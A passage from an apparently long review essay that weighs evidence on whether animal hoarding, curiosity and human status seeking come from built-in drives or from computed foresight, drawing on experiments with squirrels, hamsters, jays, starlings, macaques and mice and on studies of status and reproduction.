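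Hoarding also varies with local conditions. *The effect of dominance on food hoarding* (2001), another theoretical model, predicts more hoarding in harsher environments. In a field experiment, willow tits stored more food as conditions got worse. Low-ranking birds stored faster than dominant ones, but dominant birds showed a larger increase. Selection could produce this flexibility by making the drive to hoard stronger when food is short, so the flexibility doesn't show that the birds foresee winter.

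### Evidence for a drive to hoard

To test whether squirrels have to learn to bury nuts, the ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt reared them in isolation on food they could not bury. According to Lernhelfer's *Kaspar-Hauser-Versuche*, a German educational article, such squirrels ate only powdered food until someone offered them a nut. They then scratched at the ground, laid the nut down, covered it and pressed the ground firm, as experienced squirrels do.

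These squirrels buried nuts without ever having seen another squirrel bury anything or having dug up a nut in winter. Their behaviour therefore passes the test of appearing before the animal could have learned its use. But the burying could be an inborn reflex set off by the sight of a nut, so it doesn't show that the squirrels wanted to store food.

After a period without food, rats and mice eat more, while Siberian hamsters eat about as much as usual but hoard far more. Timothy Bartness and his colleagues used this difference to study hoarding separately from eating. Keen-Rhinehart, Ondek and Schneider (2013) review the findings in *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior*.

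Ghrelin, a stomach hormone, rises when a hamster goes without food. When researchers gave hamsters enough ghrelin to match the level reached after a 48-hour fast, the animals at first ate slightly more, and then hoarded much more for a long time. Leptin, a hormone linked to the body's fat stores, reduced the extra hoarding that fasting or ghrelin caused.

Ghrelin stimulates the AgRP neurons, which also control eating in mice. These neurons release AgRP and neuropeptide Y (NPY). Injecting either one into a hamster's brain greatly increases hoarding but barely increases eating. NPY affects eating through the Y5 receptor and hoarding through the Y1 receptor. Damage to the arcuate nucleus, the part of the hypothalamus that contains the AgRP neurons, weakens NPY's effect on eating but not on hoarding.

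Eating and hoarding also differ in timing. Hamsters injected with both substances ate more within an hour, while two areas in and near the hypothalamus became active. Their hoarding increased 4 to 14 hours after the injection. By then two further areas were active, the central nucleus of the amygdala and the subzona incerta.

So hoarding in hamsters is not just a by-product of the urge to eat. The ghrelin experiment changed the hormone but not the hamster's food supply. A hamster that predicted its needs from what it knew about its supply would have had little reason to start hoarding. The result fits a drive better, although, as with hunger, separate control doesn't rule out a planner that uses ghrelin as a sign of low reserves. Ghrelin can't be the only cause of hoarding, because drugs that block it reduce the hoarding that follows a fast but don't eliminate it.

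Hoarding may be rewarding in itself. In Mongolian gerbils, it activates cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that habitual hoarders find the act especially rewarding. But in *Increased Feeding and Food Hoarding following Food Deprivation*, both feeding and hoarding activated dopamine cells in Brandt's voles, so the activity could reflect the reward of handling food after a fast.

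In jays, hoarding depends more on appetite. Clayton and Dickinson (1999) fed scrub-jays powdered peanuts or powdered dog food, which the birds could eat but not hide. The jays then hid less food overall, especially the kind they had just eaten. Eating a food also reduces a jay's appetite for it, so a food's current value to a jay seems to affect both eating and hiding. But jays with no suitable food to hide will hide stones. They can't eat stones, so neither present appetite nor future hunger explains this behaviour well.

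Brea and colleagues compared these possibilities by simulating the jays. The simulation matched two of the experiments on appetite better when hiding depended on hunger, and another experiment better when hiding depended only on how much food the bird had recently hidden. The urge to hide food may therefore depend partly on appetite and partly on a separate control.

### What animals do when their stores fail

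If an animal hoards only for what it will get back, it should stop when it gets nothing back. De Kort and colleagues (2007) let eight scrub-jays hide worms in one tray while a clear plastic cover blocked a second. Before letting the birds search both trays a day later, the experimenters moved four birds' worms to the second tray and left the other four birds' worms in place. After two rounds, the birds could hide food in either tray. Those whose worms had been moved preferred the second tray, and the others preferred the first.

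In an earlier experiment, Clayton and colleagues (2005) replaced the worms that jays had hidden with foul-tasting ones. After two trials the jays were hiding fewer worms than peanuts, and by the fourth they had almost stopped hiding worms. They still chose fresh worms over peanuts when they could eat either, so they had not lost their taste for worms. On half the trials, four days passed between hiding and recovery, far longer than the delays over which reward usually changes behaviour directly.

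The jays had learned what was worth hiding and where, but they kept hiding food. They hid more peanuts as they gave up on worms, and they switched trays when stores in the first one failed. Neither experiment made every store fail, so neither shows whether a jay would stop hoarding altogether. Rats adjusted much less. McKenzie, Bird and Roberts (2005) found that rats kept storing food in places where it always disappeared or went bad, even when they returned only 45 minutes later. A drive to store food would explain this, but so would a failure to connect the loss with having stored the food earlier.

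Jays take account of consequences when they search for food they have hidden. In another 1999 experiment, Clayton and Dickinson let jays hide peanuts in one tray and dog food in another, then fed them one of the foods until they wanted less of it. The experimenters emptied both trays before the search, so the birds had to rely on memory. The jays searched more in the tray where they had hidden the other food. Jays may therefore have a drive to store food and also work out where to look for it.

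### Do jays store for tomorrow's needs?

The strongest evidence for computation would be a jay storing food because it foresaw a need it did not yet feel. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can foresee such needs. In 2007, two experiments by Nicola Clayton's group at Cambridge challenged that view.

In the first experiment by Raby and colleagues, scrub-jays spent each of six mornings in one of two compartments. Only one compartment ever had food during the first two hours. On the sixth evening the jays could hide food in both compartments for the first time, and they hid more in the one without breakfast. In the second experiment, one compartment had peanuts in the morning and the other had food pellets. The jays hid more of each food in the compartment that didn't have it in the morning. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth said in Science News Explores' *A meal plan for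 birds* that these were the first tests in any animal to meet the definition of planning.

Correia and colleagues tested whether scrub-jays could store a food they did not currently want. The birds ate one food until their appetite for it fell, and then could hide food. Before some of the birds recovered their stores, the experimenters reduced their appetite for a different food, so that they would want the first food again. These birds came to store more of the food they would want later. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports that the psychologists Suddendorf and Corballis disputed this result, arguing that the jays had not preferred to store the food that would become more desirable.

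*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes two simpler explanations. One is that when a jay recovers a food it wants, it remembers hiding that food, and the reward makes the jay more likely to hide the same food again. This could explain the result of Correia and colleagues, whose birds hid and recovered food several times, but it can't explain the results of Raby and colleagues, whose birds hid food only once.

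The other explanation, from Shettleworth, covers that case. Jays may tend to hide a food wherever they have found little of it before. This would spread their supplies evenly, so a thief that raided one kind of food or one place would not get everything. A jay with this tendency would put food in the compartment where it had not been given breakfast, even if it had no expectations about the next morning.

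Raby and colleagues could not distinguish this tendency from planning, because each compartment's breakfast was the same every day. Amodio and colleagues therefore made each compartment alternate between having food and having none from one visit to the next. Their Eurasian jays visited three compartments in turn over nine days, with food only every other day. For birds that found food on the first day, the pattern was as follows:

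| Compartment | Past visits | Next visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | food, none, food | day 10: none |
| 2 | none, food, none | day 11: food |
| 3 | food, none, food | day 12: none |

A jay that evened out its supplies would hide the most food in compartment 2, where food had been scarcest, while one that planned would hide food in compartment 1 and perhaps also in compartment 3. The six birds tested did neither reliably. One jay hid 9, 8 and 8 items in the three compartments, and another hid 8, 7 and 7. In the statistical comparison, hiding food equally in all three compartments had a probability of 0.72, evening out supplies 0.16 and planning 0.002.

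An earlier version with two foods gave a similar result. One bird hid 28 peanuts, spread fairly evenly over the compartments, and no macadamia nuts, while another hid nothing. The best explanation was that individual birds preferred different foods and ignored the compartments.

These results rule out a very large effect of planning under these conditions, but not a smaller one. Each bird had only one test in each experiment. The jays also had just 15 minutes in a compartment on each visit, compared with two hours in the experiments by Raby and colleagues. And they had to keep track of a changing pattern that a wild jay would rarely meet.

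In a 2021 experiment based on the breakfast procedure, Canada jays hid food where it was usually available, the opposite of what scrub-jays had done. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* counts this as a failure to replicate the scrub-jay result in another species. Canada jays depend heavily on stored food in winter, so if hoarders needed foresight, these birds should have been likely to show it. Brea and colleagues point out that the sample of six birds may have been too small.

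The evidence from appetite that animals plan for future needs is also mixed across species. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that squirrel monkeys passed a test of planning for a future need, while rats and rhesus macaques appeared to fail. In an experiment by Cheke and Clayton, Eurasian jays stored food for later needs that differed from their present ones, but learning from earlier recoveries of food could also explain that result.

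### How much simple learning can explain

Brea and colleagues simulated a jay to test how much learning without foresight could explain. The simulated jay has hunger, a memory of what it hid where and when, and an adjustable preference for hiding food in each place. If it is hungry near a possible hiding place, its preference for hiding food there slowly rises. The preference rises further if the jay later finds fresh food there, and falls if the food is missing or spoiled. The first rule is enough to produce the breakfast result. After being hungry in one compartment on several mornings, the jay hides more food there without imagining a future morning.

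The researchers then ran 28 published experiments on the simulated birds. With as many birds as the original experiments used, about half of the simulated experiments reproduced the statistical significance of the main result. With ten times as many birds, 85 to 90 per cent did. A rival simulation, which planned by replaying past events, did no better overall. When the researchers removed the learning of hiding preferences, the simulation got worse only on the planning experiments, so in the simulation this learning produced the behaviour that had been attributed to planning.

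The comparison shows that the results don't require foresight, but it doesn't show that jays lack it. The good fit is also less impressive because the researchers fitted the simulation to each experiment separately, and no single group of settings captured the large differences between experiments. The simulated jays also had a built-in tendency to hide food, and the researchers estimated its strength for each kind of food and even for stones. Learning changed where and what the simulated jays hid, but it did not explain why they hid anything.

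*No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* found no sign that the birds considered how long food would stay hidden when they cached it, even though scrub-jays remember how long ago they hid food when they search for it. A planner would have reason to consider the delay, because insects rot and a longer delay gives thieves more time to find the food.

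Scrub-jays' precautions against theft have led to a similar dispute. If another jay watches a scrub-jay hide food, the hoarder often returns alone and moves the food, which researchers call re-caching. Emery and Clayton (2001) found that jays that had stolen food before did this often, while jays that had never stolen hardly did it at all. The birds never got to recover the food they had moved, so reward in the experiment could not have taught them to move it. Emery and Clayton inferred that a jay uses its own experience as a thief to predict what the watcher will do.

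Van der Vaart and colleagues proposed a simpler account, using a computer model in which the same drive makes jays hide food and re-cache it. Stress strengthens this drive. A jay becomes stressed when a dominant bird watches it. It also becomes stressed when the onlooker distracts it, so that it forgets where it hid food and believes the food has gone missing. A stressed jay hides more food, including food it has just dug up, without any idea of what the other bird knows.

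*Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* tested the stress explanation by exposing jays to the actual theft of their stores, and rejected it. Other simple explanations remain possible. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory* acknowledges that some of the evidence that Eurasian jays protect their stores flexibly has failed to replicate. Even if scrub-jays foresee theft, they could be protecting stores that a drive to hoard led them to make.

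### The first autumn

A young squirrel burying its first nut has not yet lived through a winter, so it can't have learned from experience that buried nuts are useful then. In Rayo and Robson's model, inherited information is more precise than an animal's own experience, but here the squirrel has no relevant experience at all.

The long delay would make learning difficult even for an older squirrel. If it learned by the step-by-step method that gave the oak its value, with a discount factor of 0.9 and one step a day, burying a nut 120 days before eating it would be worth only 0.9¹²⁰, or about three millionths, of the value of eating it. Remembering the burial could help the squirrel connect it with the later meal, as it may do in jays, but only after the squirrel had buried a nut and recovered it. A built-in reward for burying would work from the first day, without that experience.

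Some hoarders can learn from experience sooner. Scrub-jays store food all year and may recover it within hours, so a young scrub-jay could learn long before its first winter that hidden food is still there later. A squirrel that stores food only for the winter can't learn this in advance. If it doesn't start storing food until it has been through a winter without enough to eat, it may starve in its first one.

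## Exploration and curiosity in rats, monkeys and birds

A buried nut is worth roughly one winter meal. Information is harder to value because it helps an animal only by changing what it does later. To put a value on inspecting an unfamiliar bush, an animal would have to estimate what it might find, how each finding would change its later choices, and how much better off it would then be.

### What one look is worth

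Suppose a bird feeds at a familiar bush, where each visit yields a berry with probability 0.5. A new bush is equally likely to be rich, with a probability of 0.8 per visit, or poor, with a probability of 0.1. The chance of a berry on the first visit to the new bush is 0.45, so a bird that considered only its next visit would never try it.

If the bird has two visits left, it should try the new bush first. With probability 0.45 it finds a berry, and the chance that the bush is rich then rises from 1/2 to 8/9. Another visit there would yield 0.72 berries on average, so the bird should stay. If it finds nothing, the chance that the bush is rich falls to 2/11, another visit would yield only 0.23, and the bird should go back to the familiar bush. The second visit is therefore worth

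0.45 × 0.72 + 0.55 × 0.5 ≈ 0.60.

The two visits together yield 1.05 berries, compared with 1 at the familiar bush, because the bird gets 0.05 less on the first visit and 0.10 more on the second. With ten visits left, the bird could try the new bush once, then stay if it found a berry and leave if it didn't. Even this crude plan yields 0.45 + 9 × 0.60 = 5.85 berries, which is 0.85 more than the familiar bush would. With only one visit left, trying the new bush loses 0.05 of a berry. The value of trying it therefore depends on how long the bird will be able to use what it learns.

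A full calculation soon becomes very large. If both bushes are new, each visit has two possible choices and two possible outcomes, so ten visits have 4¹⁰ possible histories, about a million. The bird could merge many of them by keeping only running totals. But a real bird has far more than two bushes, their yields change, and a look at one may also reveal a hiding place or a predator. In *To know or not to know?*, a review of curiosity in animals, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) suggest that curiosity is useful because it leads animals to learn about their surroundings even when they could not compute what the information will be worth.

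A simple bonus can replace much of the calculation. Suppose the bird gets an extra reward of 0.2 for visiting a bush it has never tried, which halves with each visit to that bush. Each time, the bird chooses the bush with the higher total of expected berries and bonus. The familiar bush, whose bonus has faded to almost nothing, scores 0.5.

| Experience of the new bush | Expected berries | Bonus | Sum | Choice |
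|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 | New bush |
| One visit, a berry | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.82 | New bush |
| One visit, nothing | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.33 | Familiar bush |

These choices match the full calculation for two visits, although the bird never looks beyond the next one. The bonus need not be precise, because any first bonus above 0.05 makes the bird try the new bush, and any second bonus below 0.27 lets it leave after finding nothing. But the bonus causes mistakes when the number of visits left changes. With one visit left, the bird still tries the new bush and loses 0.05 on average. With fifty left, it gives up on the new bush after one failure, when it should try again.

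Barto, Singh and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, propose a similar reward for artificial learners. The reward should shrink with repetition so that the learner moves on to other activities. It can sometimes reward useless activities, as long as it identifies promising ones and doesn't miss too many. Selection can produce a novelty bonus in simulated agents, although some trained agents explore without one.

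### Hull's theory and the evidence against it

Clark Hull's theory tied drives to bodily needs, so it had no place for a built-in reward for novelty. Anything beyond those needs could attract an animal only as a secondary reward. A rat would therefore explore only because exploring had previously led to food, water or safety.

By the 1950s, several findings were hard to reconcile with this account. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward. He argued that monkeys must have a drive to manipulate things. Singh and colleagues list other examples. Under some conditions hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rats would cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys would press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Experimenters could also use the chance to explore as a reward for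 training other behaviour.

The grid shows how strongly rats want to explore, but they might want to because they have often found food in new places. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne thought this explanation increasingly unlikely, partly because exploration appears so soon after birth, before children have had much chance to learn that it leads to food or comfort. The opportunity to explore also stays attractive when it is no longer paired with a primary reward such as food, whereas a secondary, or learned, reward would lose its appeal.

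The early start is the stronger argument, because secondary rewards can take a long time to fade, and an animal that explores will occasionally find something good, which would renew the association. Both arguments count only against secondary reward, so they don't rule out that animals are born knowing that unfamiliar places often contain useful things.

Berlyne also proposed that moderate novelty is the most attractive, because too much becomes unpleasant. Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (2026), using a touchscreen game that gave no reward. Japanese macaques chose between two buttons that made a puppet appear, and the puppet's position varied more with one button than with the other. When the monkeys could perceive the difference, their choices shifted towards the button with intermediate variation, whether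 the other button had less variation or more.

A bonus that grew with uncertainty would have favoured the highest level. A reward for making progress in learning could explain the result better, because an animal learns little from events it can already predict or can't predict at all. Ajuwon and colleagues describe similar evidence from human infants, who look longest at the sequences they are learning from fastest.

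### Paying for information that cannot be used

If an animal seeks information only when it has worked out that it will be useful, it should not give up anything to get information it cannot use. Experimenters have tested this by letting animals find out early whether a reward is coming, when they cannot change the outcome.

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (2009), Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka gave two rhesus macaques a choice between two coloured targets. Whichever target a monkey chose, it was equally likely to receive a large or a small amount of water a few seconds later. One target produced a symbol that revealed the amount in advance, and the other produced a meaningless symbol. Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative target about 80 per cent of the time, and the other was choosing it almost always.

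The monkeys might have used the information to prepare their mouths for the water, so in a second task a later symbol always revealed the amount well before the water arrived, whatever the monkey had chosen. Both monkeys still preferred to find out immediately, and they switched targets when the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours.

These monkeys gave up no water for the information, but other monkeys have accepted smaller rewards for it. In a 2015 experiment with video gambles by Tommy Blanchard and colleagues, monkeys chose the gamble that revealed the result at once even when its winnings were up to 25 per cent smaller, according to Innovations Report's *Curious Monkeys Share Our Thirst for Knowledge*. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* reports that one monkey gave up juice worth 16 per cent of the average expected reward,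 and human participants gave up 17 per cent.

Starlings gave up far more. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) offered hungry starlings two options, each with a ten-second wait. The informative option led to food 20 per cent of the time, and a coloured light showed immediately whether food was coming. The other led to food 50 per cent of the time, but its lights didn't show whether food was coming. The six birds came to choose the informative option 99.9 per cent of the time, so they missed out on 60 per cent of the food they could have had.

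When the experimenters lowered the informative option's chance of food to 10 per cent, the birds kept choosing it and lost 80 per cent of the available food. At 5 per cent they varied more, choosing it about three quarters of the time on average. They abandoned it only when it never led to food.

The starlings understood what the lights meant. When they could choose between the lights, they preferred the one that guaranteed food to the uncertain ones in more than 80 per cent of choices, and they chose the one that meant no food in about 5 per cent. They also had up to 420 trials a day in which to learn that the information was useless. Pigeons also give up rewards for information they cannot use, and *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* reports the same behaviour in rats and human gamblers.

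### A foraging rule instead of curiosity

Vasconcelos and colleagues do not conclude that starlings value information for its own sake. In the wild, a predator can give up a chase once it sees that the prey is certain to escape, and look for something else. It rarely has to wait for food that it knows isn't coming, so selection may never have produced a mechanism that counts such waiting against an option.

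Suppose a starling leaves those waits out. In 100 choices of the informative option, it gets 20 meals and counts only the 200 seconds it spent waiting for them, or one meal every 10 seconds. In 100 choices of the other option, it gets 50 meals and counts all 1,000 seconds, or one meal every 20 seconds. The informative option looks twice as good. It still does when its chance of food falls to 10 per cent, because the bird then counts 100 seconds for 10 meals. This explains why the starlings barely responded as the food became scarcer.

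The model can be written more generally. Let p be the chance of catching the prey, s the time spent searching, t the time spent chasing and h the time spent eating. The rates of food intake are

p/(s + t + ph) without information, and p/(s + pt + ph) for a predator that abandons hopeless chases.

If the animal also ignores s, the second rate becomes 1/(t + h), which does not depend on p at all.

This result depends on ignoring search time. The experiment had 25 seconds between trials. If a predator spent 25 seconds searching and could abandon hopeless chases, it would get one meal every 135 seconds from the informative prey and one every 70 seconds from the other, not counting eating time. The starlings' choice would therefore be poor even if they could use the information. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that search time does not affect the choice because animals learn the value of each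 option relative to the same surroundings. Wild animals also usually meet prey one at a time, so they seldom have to make such a comparison.

In another experiment, the informative light came on only after the ten-second wait, just before the outcome. The starlings almost always chose the option with more food. The foraging model predicts this, since there was no longer any wait during which the bird knew that food wasn't coming. But a bird that disliked uncertainty would do the same, because information that late would barely shorten the uncertainty.

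Another explanation is secondary reward. The light that signals food may become attractive, while the light that signals no food deters the animal only slightly. Pigeons fit this explanation, since they don't seem to seek signals that only indicate no food. Rats fit it less well, because they preferred the informative option even without a distinct signal for food. Starlings first preferred the other option but later did the same as rats, though the absence of the no-food light could itself have become a signal for food.

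Goldfish are a further difficulty for this explanation. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (2025), by Ajuwon and colleagues, reports that the fish learned what the signals meant but showed no preference for advance information. If ordinary learning from reward were enough to produce the preference, goldfish should have had it. The foraging model has its own difficulty, because its original version did not predict that rats would stop choosing the informative option when it meant giving up a lot of reward.

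The evidence that information is itself rewarding is strongest for macaques, whose preference for information grows with their uncertainty. Even in macaques, more than one mechanism may drive exploration. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (2016) found that both the desire to reduce uncertainty and the attraction of reward signals shaped where monkeys looked.

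If the foraging model is right, starlings have a drive for food and a faulty way of counting time, rather than a drive for information. They also do not work out the value of information case by case, since they kept giving up food for it through thousands of trials in which it was useless.

### Brain circuits for novelty

Unfamiliar objects attract animals even when they reveal nothing about a coming reward. In *A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior*, Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues (2021) traced part of the mechanism in mice to the zona incerta, a small structure beneath the thalamus. Inhibitory neurons in its middle part were essential for the decision to investigate an object or another mouse. A signal from the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, started the exploration. The neurons then promoted close investigation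 by inhibiting the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain.

In Neuroscience News' *Brain Mechanism of Curiosity Unraveled*, Ahmadlou explained that activating the zona incerta made mice interact more with new objects and other mice, compared with familiar objects and food. *Seeking motivation and reward* reports that turning the pathway up or down changed how much the mice investigated in depth but not how much they investigated superficially.

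Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2022), in *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, studied the same region in monkeys. When a monkey looked at a familiar pattern on a screen, another pattern replaced it. Some familiar patterns always led to a new pattern, and others always led to another familiar one. The monkey received the same juice at the same time wherever it looked. All four monkeys looked sooner at the patterns that led to new ones.

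Of 103 neurons recorded in the zona incerta, 22 were more active on trials with novelty and 2 were less active. When the researchers temporarily silenced the region on one side of the brain, the monkeys' bias towards novelty shrank for objects on the opposite side of the screen, but not significantly for objects on the same side. A general loss of motivation therefore can't easily explain the effect. Part of the temporal cortex, which is involved in recognising objects, signalled coming novelty before the zona incerta did and may be the source of the zona incerta's signal.

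Dopamine neurons were much less involved. Only 2 of the 32 that Ogasawara and colleagues recorded distinguished novelty from familiarity. But in Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's experiment, the dopamine neurons that responded to water also responded to signs that information was coming, and more strongly in the monkey that preferred information more. The results may differ because the symbols in Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's experiment concerned a coming reward, while the new patterns in the other experiment did not. If so, what people call curiosity could include at least two motivations, one closely tied to the reward system and another that is more independent of it.

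Other evidence complicates this division. Barto and colleagues cite recordings in which new stimuli excited dopamine cells until the stimuli became familiar. *Reduction in the activity of VTA/SNc dopaminergic neurons underlies aging-related decline* links the loss of novelty seeking in old age to weaker dopamine activity. In *Zona incerta*, Wilt, Magnard and colleagues (2025) describe that region's role in a wide range of behaviour, including eating and drinking, so it is not devoted to curiosity either.

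The monkeys' behaviour is better evidence of a drive than the location of the neurons, because the monkeys kept seeking new patterns that never brought them extra juice. In *The zona incerta in control of novelty seeking and investigation across species* (2022), Monosov, Ogasawara and colleagues suggest why mammals might need such a drive. Many organisms cope with new conditions by reproducing and evolving quickly, but mammals do both slowly and have to rely on their nervous systems. They therefore seek or avoid new objects before learning what those objects are worth. A value function can estimate the worth of an unknown object only from its resemblance to known ones, but a reward for novelty can bring the animal close enough to learn more.

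## Status seeking in primates and humans

An animal can rise in rank only if another falls, whereas every squirrel in a wood can store more nuts and every starling in a flock can learn more about its surroundings. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) defines status as relative access to contested resources within a group, particularly the deference or admiration of its members. Status in this sense is necessarily useful, but it is much harder to establish whether animals or people also want it for its own sake.

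### Rank won by force and rank given freely

In *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished prestige from dominance. Dominant individuals get their way because others fear them. Prestigious ones have skills or knowledge that others value, and people defer to them freely, hoping to get help or learn something. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) describe this exchange in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, a review of research on people. For example, a man who has to give a speech might show respect to a skilled speaker so that she will be more willing to advise him. He can judge only how useful she seems, so a confident but incompetent person can also win respect.

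Von Rueden and Jaeggi argue that prestige matters more among humans than among other primates, because people depend on one another to produce food and raise children. People also often band together against anyone who tries to rule by force. Researchers disagree about how much force still contributes to human rank. Some think that coercion plays little or no part, according to Zeng et al. in *Dominance in humans*. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, distinguish theories that explain status by competence, by conflict and by both. Rank based on prestige and rank based on force also overlap, since groups often prefer physically imposing men as leaders.

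Among the Tsimane, who live in the Bolivian Amazon, both kinds of status were associated with having more children. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that men who could win physical fights had more children within marriage and more affairs than other men their age. The same was true of prestigious men, whose children were also less likely to die.

### How much status adds to reproduction

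Von Rueden and Jaeggi tested whether this pattern is general by combining 288 results from 46 studies of men in 33 nonindustrial societies. The overall effect of status on reproductive success was 0.19, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.31. This is almost the same as a correlation of 0.19, so status accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in men's reproduction.

The same method gave an effect of 0.80 for male rank and mating success in other primates. The paper's summary calls this a correlation, but the analysis used a transformed scale (Fisher's Z) on which 0.80 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66. Rank would then account for about 44 per cent of the variation. The human effect was smaller even when the measure was mating success, and it varied with the measure and the marriage system:

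| Measure of men's reproduction | Societies with polygyny | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving offspring | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Survival of children | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Quality of wife (such as her age or productivity) | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The number of surviving offspring is the closest of these measures to fitness, and its link with status was about a third weaker under monogamy. High-status men had more surviving children mainly because they fathered more, not because they kept more of them alive.

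Many foragers have little material wealth and no chiefs, but the effect of men's status on their reproduction was not significantly different among foragers than among people who produce food. It was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who grow food in garden plots, 0.18 among farmers with ploughs and 0.29 among herders. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* likewise found, in 90 human populations, that inequality in reproduction varied little with the way people got their food. If ancestral foragers resembled modern ones, men's status could have affected their reproduction, and selection could have favoured status seeking, long before people began to farm.

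Natural selection can act on even a small advantage if it lasts for many generations. But most of the 288 results concern traits that tend to bring status, such as strength, hunting skill and wealth. A good hunter might have more surviving children because they eat better, regardless of his status.

### Four criteria for a fundamental motive

Anderson and colleagues define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that a person receives for seeming useful to others, so their review covers prestige but not dominance. They call a motive fundamental if it is universal, does not derive from another motive, produces a wide range of goal-directed behaviour, and affects long-term well-being and health when satisfied.

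Many studies link status to well-being. In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, the average association between status and happiness was 0.45. When business students graduated and took jobs, their happiness rose if they gained status in their new group and fell if they lost it. In another study, researchers exposed 106 people to a cold virus, and those who had ranked themselves lower in their community were more likely to fall ill. Several other studies linked a low self-ranking to poor health, even after allowing for income, education and habits such as smoking.

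Most of this evidence is correlational, though there are some experiments. When researchers asked people to imagine meeting someone of low standing, so that they would feel higher in status, those people reported greater well-being afterwards. But meeting the criterion does little to show whether status is a drive. Sleep and clean water also improve health, and someone could want clean water only to avoid disease.

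The review also finds plenty of goal-directed behaviour. People notice rank quickly. In one study, researchers photographed 96 co-workers in pairs, removed the backgrounds and asked observers which person in each pair ranked higher. The observers' estimates correlated at 0.73 with actual rank. People give more to a group when others can see them giving. They also react strongly to the risk of looking incompetent. Across 208 studies of stress, tasks in which others might judge a person badly raised the hormone cortisol more than three times as much as tasks without an audience.

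Some reactions seem far out of proportion to what is at stake. A study of killings in Detroit found that threats to status were the most common trigger of lethal conflicts between men, and that these conflicts typically began with something trivial, such as whose turn it was at a pool table. A man who wanted only his turn would hardly risk his life for it, but backing down in public may invite others to take advantage of him later, so protecting his reputation could be worth much more than the game. Insults lead to violence more often when they are public, which fits both a drive for respect and a concern about the consequences of losing it.

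The remaining behaviour is similarly ambiguous, because someone who wanted status only for its benefits would also watch for it, work for it and fear losing it. Feeling respected was associated with well-being among more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, but a desire can be nearly universal without a separate drive behind it, as the desire for money is among people who use it. Not everyone in the studies wanted to be at the top. In one study of people's own workplaces, teams and volunteer groups, 55 per cent preferred a place at or near the top. Later experiments suggested that people chose a lower place when they thought the group expected it of them.

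A fundamental motive must be an end in itself, not derived from another motive. This criterion matters most here because it comes closest to the definition of a drive. Anderson and colleagues test whether the desire for status derives from one other motive, the need to belong. In one experiment, participants received false reports of how many group members had chosen them as leader and how many wanted them in the group. Each report affected their self-esteem independently of the other. People who want to seem competent also boast and avoid asking for help, even though boasting doesn't make them better liked.

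These results are good evidence that people don't seek status merely to be liked. They don't show that people want status apart from the influence, privileges and scarce resources it brings. Those rewards would make people pursue status even without a drive for it, and Anderson and colleagues give them as one reason to expect a widespread desire for status.

### Competing for rank without wanting it

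Economists have worked out this alternative in detail. In *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1992) start from the fact that markets do not allocate everything people want, and treat status as a ranking that determines how well a person does outside the market. People in such a model can care how their income compares with other people's even if they want only goods to consume.

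A small example shows how this works. Suppose the only good school in a town gives its last place to whichever of two families earns more, and that a place is worth 30 to either. A parent who wants only goods has to choose between two situations:

| Parent's income | Other family's income | School place | Total value to the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | Worth 30 | 80 |
| 70 | 90 | None | 70 |

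Where relative income decides whose children get into the good school, a parent who wants a place there chooses a lower income if it comes with a higher rank. Anderson and colleagues cite surveys in which people likewise preferred to have more than others even if they had less in absolute terms, and take this as evidence of a desire for status. But respondents who have spent their lives in such places may be choosing what usually gets them the things they want. Respondents cared most about relative position for attractiveness, intelligence and praise from a supervisor, and least for the length of their holidays. This also fits the economic account, in which people want rank for what it gets them, because other people can use intelligence or praise to rank someone but seldom consider holidays.

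Cole and colleagues also show that people with identical preferences can end up in very different societies, with economies that grow at different rates. People have an extra reason to earn and save if income determines who gets the goods outside the market, but they may not if those goods are allocated by another ranking, such as family background.

The economic account also has a methodological advantage, because it predicts that status seeking should fade where rank no longer determines who gets what. In the lecture *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, Samuelson (2004) warned that it is too easy to explain behaviour by building a taste for it into a model, and cited a 1998 work by Postlewaite on the point. An evolutionary explanation of why people have a taste for rank adds nothing unless it predicts more than that they seek rank.

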